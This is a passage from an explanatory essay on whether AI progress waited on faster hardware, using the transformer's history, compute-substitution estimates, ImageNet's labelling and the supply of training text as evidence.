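Large efficiency gains count against any claim that AI needed a fixed minimum of hardware. With the best methods of 2019, Krizhevsky's two graphics cards could in principle have matched AlexNet in about three hours instead of five or six days. Whether faster computers were necessary depends on the best methods people could feasibly have found, which can be far better than the ones in use.

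People may not have been able to find these algorithmic improvements on the old machines. EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search through possible networks. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run, so their 44-fold gain does not account for the computing used in such a search. An improvement that depends on scale is even harder to find on a small computer, where it may look like a minor gain or even a loss. This gives some support to Moravec's argument about experiments on faster machines.

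The figure of 22,000 is also poor evidence that ideas mattered more than compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, only developers who trained very large models could get most of that gain, and a researcher with the same ideas but a small computer would have got perhaps a thousandth of it.

Compute can grow without faster computers. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to Hernandez and Brown. At the usual pace of Moore's Law, better chips would explain a factor of about 8, and the rest came from spending more money and using more chips at once. Moravec had expected most of the growth in compute to come from falling prices.

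These measurements don't show whether compute was the binding constraint, because that depends on how much each improvement cost. The ideas also cost money, since private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018.

The extrapolated figures allow a rough estimate of how long the field would have had to wait without the transformer. At the scale of 2023, an LSTM would have needed about 352 times more compute to match an early transformer. Hardware would take eight and a half years to improve that much at Moravec's rate of one doubling a year. The compute that developers actually used grew 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate the wait would have been about four years, which fits Aaronson's guess that the transformer saved only a few years of scaling up. The estimate assumes that LSTMs would have kept improving along the same curve, and that investors would have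 kept paying for larger models despite much worse results.

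## Whether new architectures followed from faster hardware

Even if the transformer saved only a few years of waiting for larger computers, its origin bears on Moravec's claim that software follows hardware. The transformer supports that claim if faster chips led researchers to the idea, and counts against it if they could easily have gone on missing the idea for decades with the same chips.

### The routes Moravec and Kurzweil expected

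Moravec thought that robots would lead the way. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, described four generations of general-purpose robot, each with a faster computer:

| Computer speed | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Does simple chores exactly as programmed |
| 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learns from rewards which way of doing a job works best |
| 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a simulation of its surroundings |
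| 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasons abstractly |

Moravec expected sales to pay for each step. Robot vacuum cleaners would lead to cleaning robots with arms, then to machines that could do almost any housework, and competition would keep improving them. He expected the lizard-like robots by about 2010, although his slides *Robots* give 2020. *Rise of the Robots* puts robots with human intellectual abilities at 2040.

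AI developed in nearly the opposite order from the one Moravec wanted. He wanted to add reasoning last, to a machine that already understood its physical surroundings, but language models passed university exams before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar house. He was right that a consumer market would pay for much of the progress, but that market was computer games, which paid for graphics chips.

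Moravec also misjudged which programs would benefit. In the 1998 exchange that Hanson opened, he preferred to organise robot programs in ways "more situation-specialized than neural nets". He reasoned that the brain has to rely on huge numbers of slow components, while a robot has a fast processor that carries out instructions one at a time. Chip makers later got most of their gains from parallel processing, which made AI hardware more like the brain in this respect and suited neural networks well.

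Kurzweil came closer, because he expected people to train large parallel neural networks and combine them with other methods. But he relied most on copying the brain's design, first by studying thin slices of frozen brains and, by about 2030, by sending robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries. In his reply to Lanier on Edge, he wrote that the "brain is not one big neural net", since it has hundreds of regions with different kinds of neurons and connections. GPT-3, by contrast, is a stack of 96 layers of almost identical design, and most of the differences between them come from training.

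### How faster computers could lead to better software

Faster hardware could lead to new software in at least three ways:

- Cheaper experiments: researchers can try more designs, and can try them at sizes where a good design shows its value.
- Older ideas becoming worth using: somebody has already published the method, but it is too slow to be useful until computers improve.
- Designs made to fit the chips: researchers see what new hardware does well and invent a program that takes advantage of it.

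The claim that AI had been waiting for faster computers is strongest where a method already existed and lacked only the computing power to work. Faster hardware makes experiments easier to run, but someone still has to think of the right one. An architecture designed to fit a chip also depends on the kind of chip as well as its speed.

### Convolution, the LSTM and residual connections

Convolutional networks are the clearest case of an old idea becoming worth using. Kunihiko Fukushima described an early version in 1980, drawing on studies of the visual cortex of cats. LeCun's group trained one with backpropagation in 1989. Such a network first won the ImageNet contest 23 years later, after training on two graphics cards. Neuroscience contributed to the design, as Kurzweil hoped, but through experiments with electrodes around 1960 rather than detailed brain scans.

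Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997 to solve a problem Hochreiter had analysed mathematically. In an ordinary recurrent network, the error signal travels back through every step of the text. If each step passes on 90 per cent of it, only about 0.003 per cent is left after 100 steps, so the network can't learn connections between distant words. The LSTM adds new information to a running memory, which lets the signal travel back with much less loss. Finding this design took only mathematics and small experiments. Faster computers later made it useful for large jobs, and by 2016 Google was using LSTMs in its translation service.

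Residual connections are a better case for cheaper experiments. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on. Their solution was to add each block's input to its output:

output = x + F(x)

The block outputs F(x) + x, where x is the input and F(x) is what the block calculates from it. If the block has nothing useful to contribute, F(x) only has to be zero, whereas a plain block would have to learn to copy its input. The addition takes almost no computing time, and it let the researchers train a network of 152 layers. They came across the problem because they had the computing power to train very deep networks. But the 56-layer network worked on tiny photographs and had fewer than a million parameters, so a patient researcher could have run into the same problem years earlier.

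| Design | Published | Prominent use at scale | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with backpropagation | 1989 | 2012 | 23 years |
| LSTM | 1997 | about 2015 | 18 years |
| Residual connections | 2015 | 2015 | Less than a year |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2018 | About a year |

The delays suggest that the main constraint changed. Designs from the 1980s and 1990s went largely unused until computers were fast enough and datasets large enough. By 2015 developers could use a good design almost as soon as somebody published it, so the main constraint may have become a shortage of better designs. Four famous successes are a small and biased sample, though, and some recent designs may go unnoticed until hardware is faster.

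### How the transformer works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a program for translation. It relies on attention, a calculation that mixes information from different tokens according to how relevant they are to one another.

The network represents each token as a list of numbers and calculates three new lists from it, called a query, a key and a value. To process the word "it" in "the cup fell and it broke", the network multiplies the query for "it" by the key for each word, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives every word a score s, which the network scales down and converts into a weight:

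weight of a word = e^s / (sum of e^s over all the words)

If "cup" scores 2 and two other words score 0, "cup" gets about 79 per cent of the weight and the others share the rest. The network then averages the words' values in those proportions, so its new representation of "it" contains mostly information from "cup". Training sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, and nobody has to label "it" as referring to the cup.

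Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014. The new step in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) was to remove the recurrent part.

A recurrent network such as an LSTM updates its memory one token at a time:

memory after token t = f(memory after token t − 1, token t)

A recurrent network can't process token 500 until it has finished with token 499, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in order, however many cores the chip has. A transformer can compare all the tokens at once during training, because the whole text is already available and the program hides later tokens from any part of the network that has to predict them. This takes about a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens, and four times as many for a text twice as long, but a graphics chip can do them in parallel.

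The advantage mainly applies to training, because a transformer still writes its output one token at a time. An LSTM can also make good use of a chip by processing many texts at once, but Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that memory limits how many will fit, especially when they are long.

They trained the smaller version of their network in 12 hours on eight graphics chips and the larger one in three and a half days. The table gives results for translation from English to German, scored by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches ones written by people:

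| System | BLEU score | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM translator, 2016 | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| Facebook's convolutional translator, 2017 | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The smaller transformer beat Google's LSTM system with a seventh of the compute. Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute by multiplying training time by the number of chips and their speed, so the estimates included time when chips sat idle. Some of the saving therefore came from keeping the chips busy, and some may have come from needing less arithmetic.

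The transformer did not need the newest hardware. The two graphics cards used to train AlexNet could each do about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At full speed, they would have taken 12 days to train the smaller transformer, about twice as long as they took to train AlexNet, a network of similar size. The cards' small memories would have slowed training, but a university group could probably have trained a useful transformer in 2012 if anyone had thought of the design.

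Still, the transformer was clearly designed with the hardware in mind. On a processor that does one thing at a time, removing the chain of steps would have saved little or no time. Other groups were also looking for ways to train in parallel. Google DeepMind published a translation network without recurrence in 2016, and Facebook's researchers published theirs a month before the transformer appeared. Both relied mainly on convolution rather than attention. Three groups worked on this problem within a year, which suggests that the chips had made it an obvious one, although only the transformer's solution lasted.

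### The hardware lottery

Moravec measured computers by speed alone. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that the kind of hardware matters too. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas can therefore look like failures for years. Hooker also warned that as chips become more specialised, it becomes "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path of research ideas."

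The Connection Machine's processors exchanged data too slowly for Moravec's own robot-mapping program, which shows that the type of hardware can matter more than its advertised power. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to AlexNet, which benefited from graphics chips, and to transformers, which may have crowded out text diffusion. Text diffusion starts with a scrambled or blank passage and refines all of it over several rounds. It is a weak example of a method that lost out because of hardware, since most text-diffusion programs contain a transformer and run well on the same chips.

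The LSTM is a better candidate, since it lost to the transformer partly because graphics chips could not train it efficiently. But Gundlach's group found that LSTMs were also less efficient than transformers when measured in FLOP, which does not depend on how well either design keeps a chip busy. Graphics chips did not rule out all recurrent designs, either. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a recurrent design whose steps can be rearranged to run in parallel on a graphics chip. It competed well with transformers of up to about three billion parameters.

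Software also shapes hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to Hooker that researchers can influence chip design, and recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Nvidia adapted its chips to the transformer, and its H100, announced in 2022, has a feature called the Transformer Engine. By then, hardware and software were each being designed around the other, so it was misleading to say that software simply followed hardware. This also makes the transformer harder to replace, as Hooker feared, because any alternative has to compete on chips designed for transformers.

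### Whether compute can replace researchers

Hanson asked Moravec in 1998 for a formula relating research progress to computers and researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate one. They wanted to know whether AI systems that did the work of researchers could keep improving software without more chips, but their results also bear on how much ideas depend on hardware. They combined research compute K and researchers' labour L into one measure of research effort:

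effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant γ sets the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They are complements when σ is below 1, so the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from companies' spending. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ per cent. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted two versions of the formula.

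In the baseline version, K is the amount of research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies used far more of it per employee, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. In the other version, useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's leading models, so K is the number of such experiments the company can afford. Each experiment became more expensive as models grew, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. That value is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the two inputs can't replace each other at all.

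Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and a company gets 100 times as much labour with the same compute. Its research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if the elasticity is zero.

Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warned that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. They said their checks gave similar results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89, which indicates complements rather than substitutes. With data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, but too uncertain to rule out a value below 1.

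Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive". It also cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed one to three. The difference would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

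Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute their research teams get, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would move with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves these bottlenecks out of its model but grants that experimental compute could be a strong complement to researchers.

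*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower kind of substitution, which is how much compute good judgement can save when choosing experiments. Human experts and AI models worked on eight AI research problems, each with up to 40 hours on a single chip. They could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI program wrote all the code. A participant who matched the best expert's score in half the computing time would get a multiplier of two.

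The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. So better choices replaced some compute on these problems. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, so their result is weak evidence about ideas that researchers can test only in very large models. It does fit Moravec's prediction in 2000 that people would delegate more and more of the search for designs to increasingly powerful machines. If AI models start to find new architectures themselves, software will follow hardware much more directly than it did in 2017.

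The transformer's history suggests that the truth lies between the two estimates. Its inventors showed its value with 12-hour runs on eight chips, without experiments the size of GPT-3. But its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so small experiments alone would have made it look much less important than it was.

### Whether the transformer counts against the thesis

Sceptics can say that the transformer was the kind of missing idea McCarthy had in mind. Suitable graphics cards existed for about five years before anyone published it, and in that time faster chips did not produce an LSTM comparable to GPT-3. Someone had to realise that attention could replace recurrence entirely. Without that idea, researchers with more chips would have kept using far more compute to get worse results.

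Defenders can reply that five years is well within the ten-year limit for the sufficient reading. The parts were available, several groups were looking for a design that trained in parallel, and the group that succeeded needed only modest experiments, which is roughly the trial and error Moravec was counting on.

The defenders have the better case on this point. Engineers with parallel chips would probably have found the transformer before long, even if the group at Google had missed it, so it was hardly a separate breakthrough. But a new architecture was needed, so the cruder claim that existing programs only had to run faster is wrong. Moravec's measure of progress also left out something important, because a processor with the same MIPS but no parallel cores would have given nobody a reason to invent the transformer.

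Moravec also proposed a test in *Rise of the Robots*. If he was wrong about computing power, people would eventually find specific human or animal skills that robots could not acquire even with enough power to match a whole brain. The eight chips that trained the first transformers together did about 7.6 × 10^13 FLOP per second, slightly less than his estimate for the human brain. The architecture behind modern language models therefore arrived before most researchers had the hardware he thought they would need.

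## Text and labelled data as a separate precondition

The first transformers learned to translate from about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. Many came from the proceedings of the European Parliament, which had been translated so that politicians could understand one another. Faster chips could not have supplied these sentences, and the transformers could not have learned to translate without such data. Data may therefore be a requirement for AI separate from computing power.

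### What forecasters said about data

Moravec took his evidence from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Hanson objected in March 1998 that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, and blamed slow progress on how much knowledge their programs still lacked. Moravec's examples therefore came from the part of AI where his claim was most likely to be true.

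Moravec replied that the pioneers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. Most human skill is unconscious, he wrote, and requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", which concedes that AI needed knowledge as well as computing power. Hanson asked whether AI would acquire that knowledge at the same pace as faster hardware. Moravec didn't fully answer. He repeated that computing power set the pace of progress, but granted that bigger systems would need far more "data gathering" than anyone had yet attempted. He expected the robot industry to do it, since robots have to collect their own information about the physical world and can't rely on a user for it as office computers can.

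Kurzweil wrote more about text but got the order wrong. In 2001 he expected computers to learn to understand documents and then to read all the world's literature. Language models acquired whatever understanding they have by training on text, because predicting the next word well requires some grasp of what the text is about. If understanding had to come first, a forecaster would not need to ask whether there was enough text to produce it.

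Douglas Lenat also assumed that a computer would need common sense before it could learn by reading. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project in Texas where people entered common sense by hand, as facts and rules in formal logic. He hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest from text. By the time he died in 2023, his staff had entered tens of millions of rules, and Cyc still depended on knowledge entered by hand.

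Entering knowledge by hand is expensive. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 article by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, cites a project that encoded a chemistry textbook for $10,000 a page. At that price, encoding a billion words, or about two million pages, would cost $20 billion.

### A billion words with free labels

Some estimates put the web at more than 500 billion words by 2001, but most researchers still trained language programs on a million or fewer. Banko and Brill worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker. Before trying to invent a better method, they tested what more text would do by training existing methods on a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task (*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, 2001).

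The task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". Nobody had to label the examples, because well-edited text already contains the right word. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in text, and it was still rising at a billion words. On "then" and "than", errors fell from 3.8 per cent with a million words to 1.2 per cent with a billion.

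More text also changed which method was best. In the companion paper *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill found that the worst of five programs, when trained on about 20 million words, beat the best trained on one million. A trivial program that only counted neighbouring words was among the best at a million words but was the worst at a billion. Researchers who compared methods on small collections of text could easily have chosen the wrong ones.

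More text could not fix every error. Banko and Brill examined the mistakes one program still made after training on a billion words. Of these, 57 per cent involved informative words that the program had never seen in training, which more text might fix. Another 42 per cent were in sentences where the program's few clues from nearby words did not settle the answer, so the program needed a better design. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, a reply from 2002, found that a billion words was not enough even to estimate how common some words are.

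Labels that people have to add are expensive. Banko and Brill calculated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour. They thought better tools might reduce the cost to a few hundred thousand dollars, but only under very optimistic assumptions.

Halevy and colleagues used the same distinction to explain why speech recognition and translation had advanced faster than some easier tasks. People translate documents and write captions every day for their own purposes, so huge numbers of examples already exist. Nobody marks up the grammar of sentences for practical reasons, so researchers have to pay experts to do it. Halevy and colleagues advised using unlabelled data wherever possible. Developers of language models later took this approach as far as it would go, since each word in a text serves as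 a label for the words before it, without anyone having to annotate it.

Halevy and colleagues were less successful at predicting which method would make the best use of the text. They warned in 2009, when the best translation programs relied on huge tables of memorised phrases, that abstract representations with no counterpart in language were hard to learn. Neural networks, which learn such representations, soon replaced the tables, so researchers had plenty of text before they knew how best to use it.

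### ImageNet's paid labellers

Photographs do not come with labels of this kind. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, wanted a collection that covered most of the objects people have words for. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. According to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, she aimed for about a thousand labelled images in each category.

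The ImageNet team first planned to have students check the pictures. According to slides from ImageNet (2017), checking 10,000 candidate pictures for each of 40,000 categories, three times per picture and at two checks a second, would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break. The team then considered letting a program do part of the sorting, but decided against it because a dataset made by a machine "can only match the best algorithms of the time."

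The ImageNet team labelled its images through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked pictures that the team had collected from search engines and the photo site Flickr. Each worker saw a definition and a set of candidate pictures, and picked the ones that matched. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the labels were 99.7 per cent precise. The full collection had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, and the contest that AlexNet won used a small part of it.

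Labelling cost much more than the chips did. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) estimates that repeating the labelling for the contest's 1.28 million training images, with ten people checking each, would cost $240,000, a couple of hundred times the price of AlexNet's two graphics cards. The limiting factor therefore depended on who was spending the money and when. In 2007 the field as a whole lacked labelled photographs, but by 2012 anybody could download them, and a research group with a little money would have done best to buy graphics cards.

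Skepticism was an obstacle as well as money. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li recalled, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea much too far. Many colleagues doubted that the programs of the time would benefit from so many pictures, and they may have been right about older methods running on slow computers.

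### From a million words to trillions of tokens

Text collections grew more erratically than computers did:

| Year | Collection or model | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Brown Corpus, a standard sample of English | 1 million words |
| 2001 | Banko and Brill | 1 billion words |
| 2006 | Google's word-sequence counts | 1 trillion words |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | about 9 billion tokens |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens |
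| 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | 15 trillion tokens |
| 2025 | Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba | 36 trillion tokens |

The jump in 2006 came from Google's machine translation team. Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, reported that researchers had usually worked with at most a few billion words, and that Google's data centres had let the team process a trillion from public web pages. Google published only counts of how often each sequence of up to five words occurred, on six DVDs. Nobody could have trained a model like GPT-3 on those counts, because they don't show how one sentence leads to the next.

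Researchers outside the search companies got whole web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that copies billions of pages and gives the copies away. Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl. Most of the text that made large language models possible was therefore free, although many writers and publishers have since objected to this use of their work.

### A language model in 1997

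A calculation can show whether text or computing power would have run out first if researchers had known about the transformer in the 1990s. Suppose that a laboratory in 1997 had collected a billion tokens, roughly the amount that Banko and Brill gathered four years later, and followed Hoffmann's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter:

parameters = 10^9 / 20 = 5 × 10^7

training compute = 6 × (5 × 10^7) × 10^9 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP

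The fastest computer of 1997, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories, did about 10^12 FLOP per second. At full speed, it would have gone through all the available text in 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days.

It could have reused the same text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, while further repetition helps less and less. Four passes would count as about 4 billion tokens, which would be enough for a model with 200 million parameters. Both numbers are four times larger, so the compute rises 16-fold to 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which would take ASCI Red about 56 days.

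The corrected version of Hoffmann's formula gives a rough idea of how good these models would have been. GPT-3 is included for comparison:

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens processed | Time on ASCI Red | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 50 million | 1 billion | 3.5 days | 3.89 |
| Four passes | 200 million | 4 billion | 56 days | 3.08 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 10,000 years | 2.01 |

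The four-pass model would have been somewhat larger than the smallest GPT-2, which was impressive for its time but not very useful. Even an infinitely fast computer would not have closed the gap, because the formula gives a loss of at least 2.46 for four passes over a billion tokens, however large the model. A laboratory that owned ASCI Red and had only a billion tokens should have spent any additional money on collecting text rather than on computing.

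Several things make the calculation too optimistic. ASCI Red simulated nuclear weapons, and its owners were very unlikely to lend it out for two months. Training programs usually run at only a fraction of a computer's full speed, so the longer run might have taken most of a year. The formula is also less reliable here because Hoffmann's experiments used more text. In addition, the transformer had not been invented in 1997.

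The assumption of a billion tokens may be too pessimistic, since researchers had collected that much text by 2001 and much more existed. Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles estimated that the web held at least 320 million pages in December 1997. At 300 words a page, that is nearly 100 billion words. Under Hoffmann's rule, a year on ASCI Red would have been enough to train on about 10 billion tokens. A determined group with a good web crawler might have collected that many, and then computing power would have been the limit again.

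Few researchers had access to ASCI Red. A 1997 home computer ran at a little over 100 MIPS, and even at one FLOP per instruction, the one-pass run would have taken about 95 years. For the median researcher, compute was by far the tighter limit, however much text was available.

In 2006, Google also had more than enough text for a large language model, long before anyone had the hardware to train one. Making full use of a trillion words would have required a model with about 50 billion parameters and 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, about as much compute as GPT-3 used. BlueGene/L had doubled in size again since mid-2005 and was still the fastest computer in the world, but it would have needed about 34 years to train the model.

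These examples follow a general rule. If the number of parameters is D/20, training on D tokens takes

6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP

so a hundred times more compute calls for only ten times more text. Text can therefore grow much more slowly than computing power without becoming the limit. The rule explains why text was seldom the tighter constraint once the web had grown large, although a model the size of GPT-3 would have been impossible without it.

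### Better text or better models

Text collections can also improve without getting larger. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment that compared improvements in data with improvements in models. They chose a public model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using different pairings of design and text, with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests rather than by loss, because losses on different text collections are not comparable.

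At the largest size, replacing the text of 2019 with that of 2025 had the same effect as using 12.0 times more compute. Updating the model design and training method over the same period had a smaller effect, equivalent to 3.7 times more compute.

The separate gains partly overlap. They multiply to a factor of 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of about 1.57 times a year, or 15 times over six years. They also reported that improvements in text and models had mostly independent effects on test scores. Their effects on compute are evidently less independent, so the ratio of three to one is only a rough division of the credit.

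Almost all of the data gain must have come from better text rather than more of it. A run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens under Hoffmann's rule, fewer than the 9 billion in the 2019 collection of Reddit-linked pages. By 2025, developers were selecting pages from most of the web, using programs trained to recognise text that raises test scores. This selection relies on software and compute, so the boundary between data and algorithms is partly a matter of definition.

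Patel and Han were also unsure whether the result applied to the largest models. They thought better model designs had mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, because they prevented failures that small runs don't have. Bad text harms a small model more than a large one because the small model has little capacity. Strict selection can even harm a large model, because it leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it dozens of times.

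The choice of tests also affected the results. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, produced worse results than the Reddit pages of 2019, probably because the tests reward knowledge of ordinary English prose. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from using text that more closely resembles the tests. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credited with many of the gains of the previous two years.

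Epoch AI's newsletter reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and that Surge AI, which supplies such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025 was about $9 billion. A company that spends sensibly buys more of whichever input brings more progress per dollar, until both bring about the same. Heavy spending on both therefore suggests that neither compute nor data was the only binding constraint by then, although managers can misjudge this as easily as researchers did in 2001.

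### How long public text will last

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to have used all of this text by some point between 2026 and 2032.

The rule for compute gives a similar date. Training on 300 trillion tokens once would take about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 54 times the compute used for Grok 4 in 2025. If the compute in large training runs keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, a single run would need that much text in about 2028. Four passes over the same text would allow 16 times as much compute, which would take another two years to reach.

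Developers may reach the limit sooner, because they often make models cheaper to run by training small ones on far more text than Hoffmann's rule suggests. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, instead of the 20 the rule suggests. But such forecasts have been too early before. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, then revised the date when it became clear that developers could repeat text and that carefully filtered web pages were as good as books.

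The shortage is worse in languages other than English. Communications of the ACM describes a survey of 205 collections of web text in these languages. Fifteen were unusable for training, and in almost 90 others fewer than half the sentences were suitable. According to the same source, near-copies of a page lead models to memorise passages instead of learning general patterns, so raw token counts exaggerate the supply.

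### Synthetic text

Developers can also have models write their training text. Banko and Brill tried something similar in 2001, when they trained ten versions of a program on a million words, let them label new examples, and kept only the labels on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 to 97.2 per cent with 100 million words, but fell to 95.9 per cent with 500 million. The same amount of correctly labelled text would have kept improving accuracy. Banko and Brill suspected that the examples on which the programs agreed were too easy and too much alike.

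Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found a more severe version of this problem in 2024. When they trained a series of language models, each on the previous model's output, the later models lost the rarer parts of the language and eventually produced nonsense. This is an extreme case, because developers normally mix synthetic text with human-written text.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures of ordinary web text and text generated by a model. When used alone, web text that a model had rewritten was no better than ordinary web text, and text generated in the style of a textbook was noticeably worse. But in the larger experiments, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster.

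If synthetic text works as training data, a little extra computation can make up for a shortage of human writing. Generating a token takes a third as much computation per parameter as training on one, so if a model with 8 billion parameters writes text for one with 70 billion, the writing adds only about 4 per cent to the computation needed for training. The shortage of text would then become a modest extra demand for chips, which would fit the hardware-bottleneck thesis well.

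But a rewritten page contains little information that the original lacked. New information has to come from another source, such as the rules of a game. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and beat the version that had started from human games. Where a computer can check the results, as it can in Go and in much of mathematics and programming, machine-made data can produce programs better than existing ones, contrary to what the ImageNet team believed. The team may still be right about subjects such as history, where no calculation can recover a fact that nobody wrote down.

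Even in late 2026, outsiders could not judge well whether synthetic data could enlarge the supply of training data without making models worse. Patel and Han took it as obvious that the leading companies used synthetic data heavily. They called its effect on models a crucial question, but they had not tested it.

### Whether cheap computers produced the data

Defenders of the thesis can reply that cheap computers produced the data. People wrote trillions of words online because ordinary households could afford computers, and they posted photographs because digital cameras had become cheap. Kurzweil treated all this as part of the same trend. He pointed out that the internet had grown from 20,000 to 80,000 connected machines in two years of the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. The reply matters because the sufficient reading fails only if AI depended on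 data that faster machines would not have led to.

The reply is strong for text. Within a few years of becoming popular, the web held hundreds of billions of words, though nobody had planned to train a language model on them. Even ImageNet followed quickly once the tools existed, going online in 2009, four years after Mechanical Turk opened.

The text came from hundreds of millions of people using modest computers, though, whereas Moravec's argument was about the power available to a single program. A laboratory given a machine of 100 million MIPS in 1985 would have had almost nothing to train a language model on. Halevy and colleagues described the web as the solution to a "sociological problem", because it led hundreds of millions of authors to share what they wrote. Even with the same chips, far less text would have been free to copy if most people had written on closed networks that charged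 for access.

Robot developers can buy the same chips as the makers of language models, but people haven't spent thirty years uploading records of the forces in their fingers during everyday tasks, as they have with text. Companies have to collect much of this data themselves, often by having people steer robot arms by remote control. Robots have improved much more slowly than language models, as one would expect if data were a separate requirement. They also need reliable hands and quick reactions, so the lack of data is probably only part of the reason.

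## The bitter lesson and what it adds

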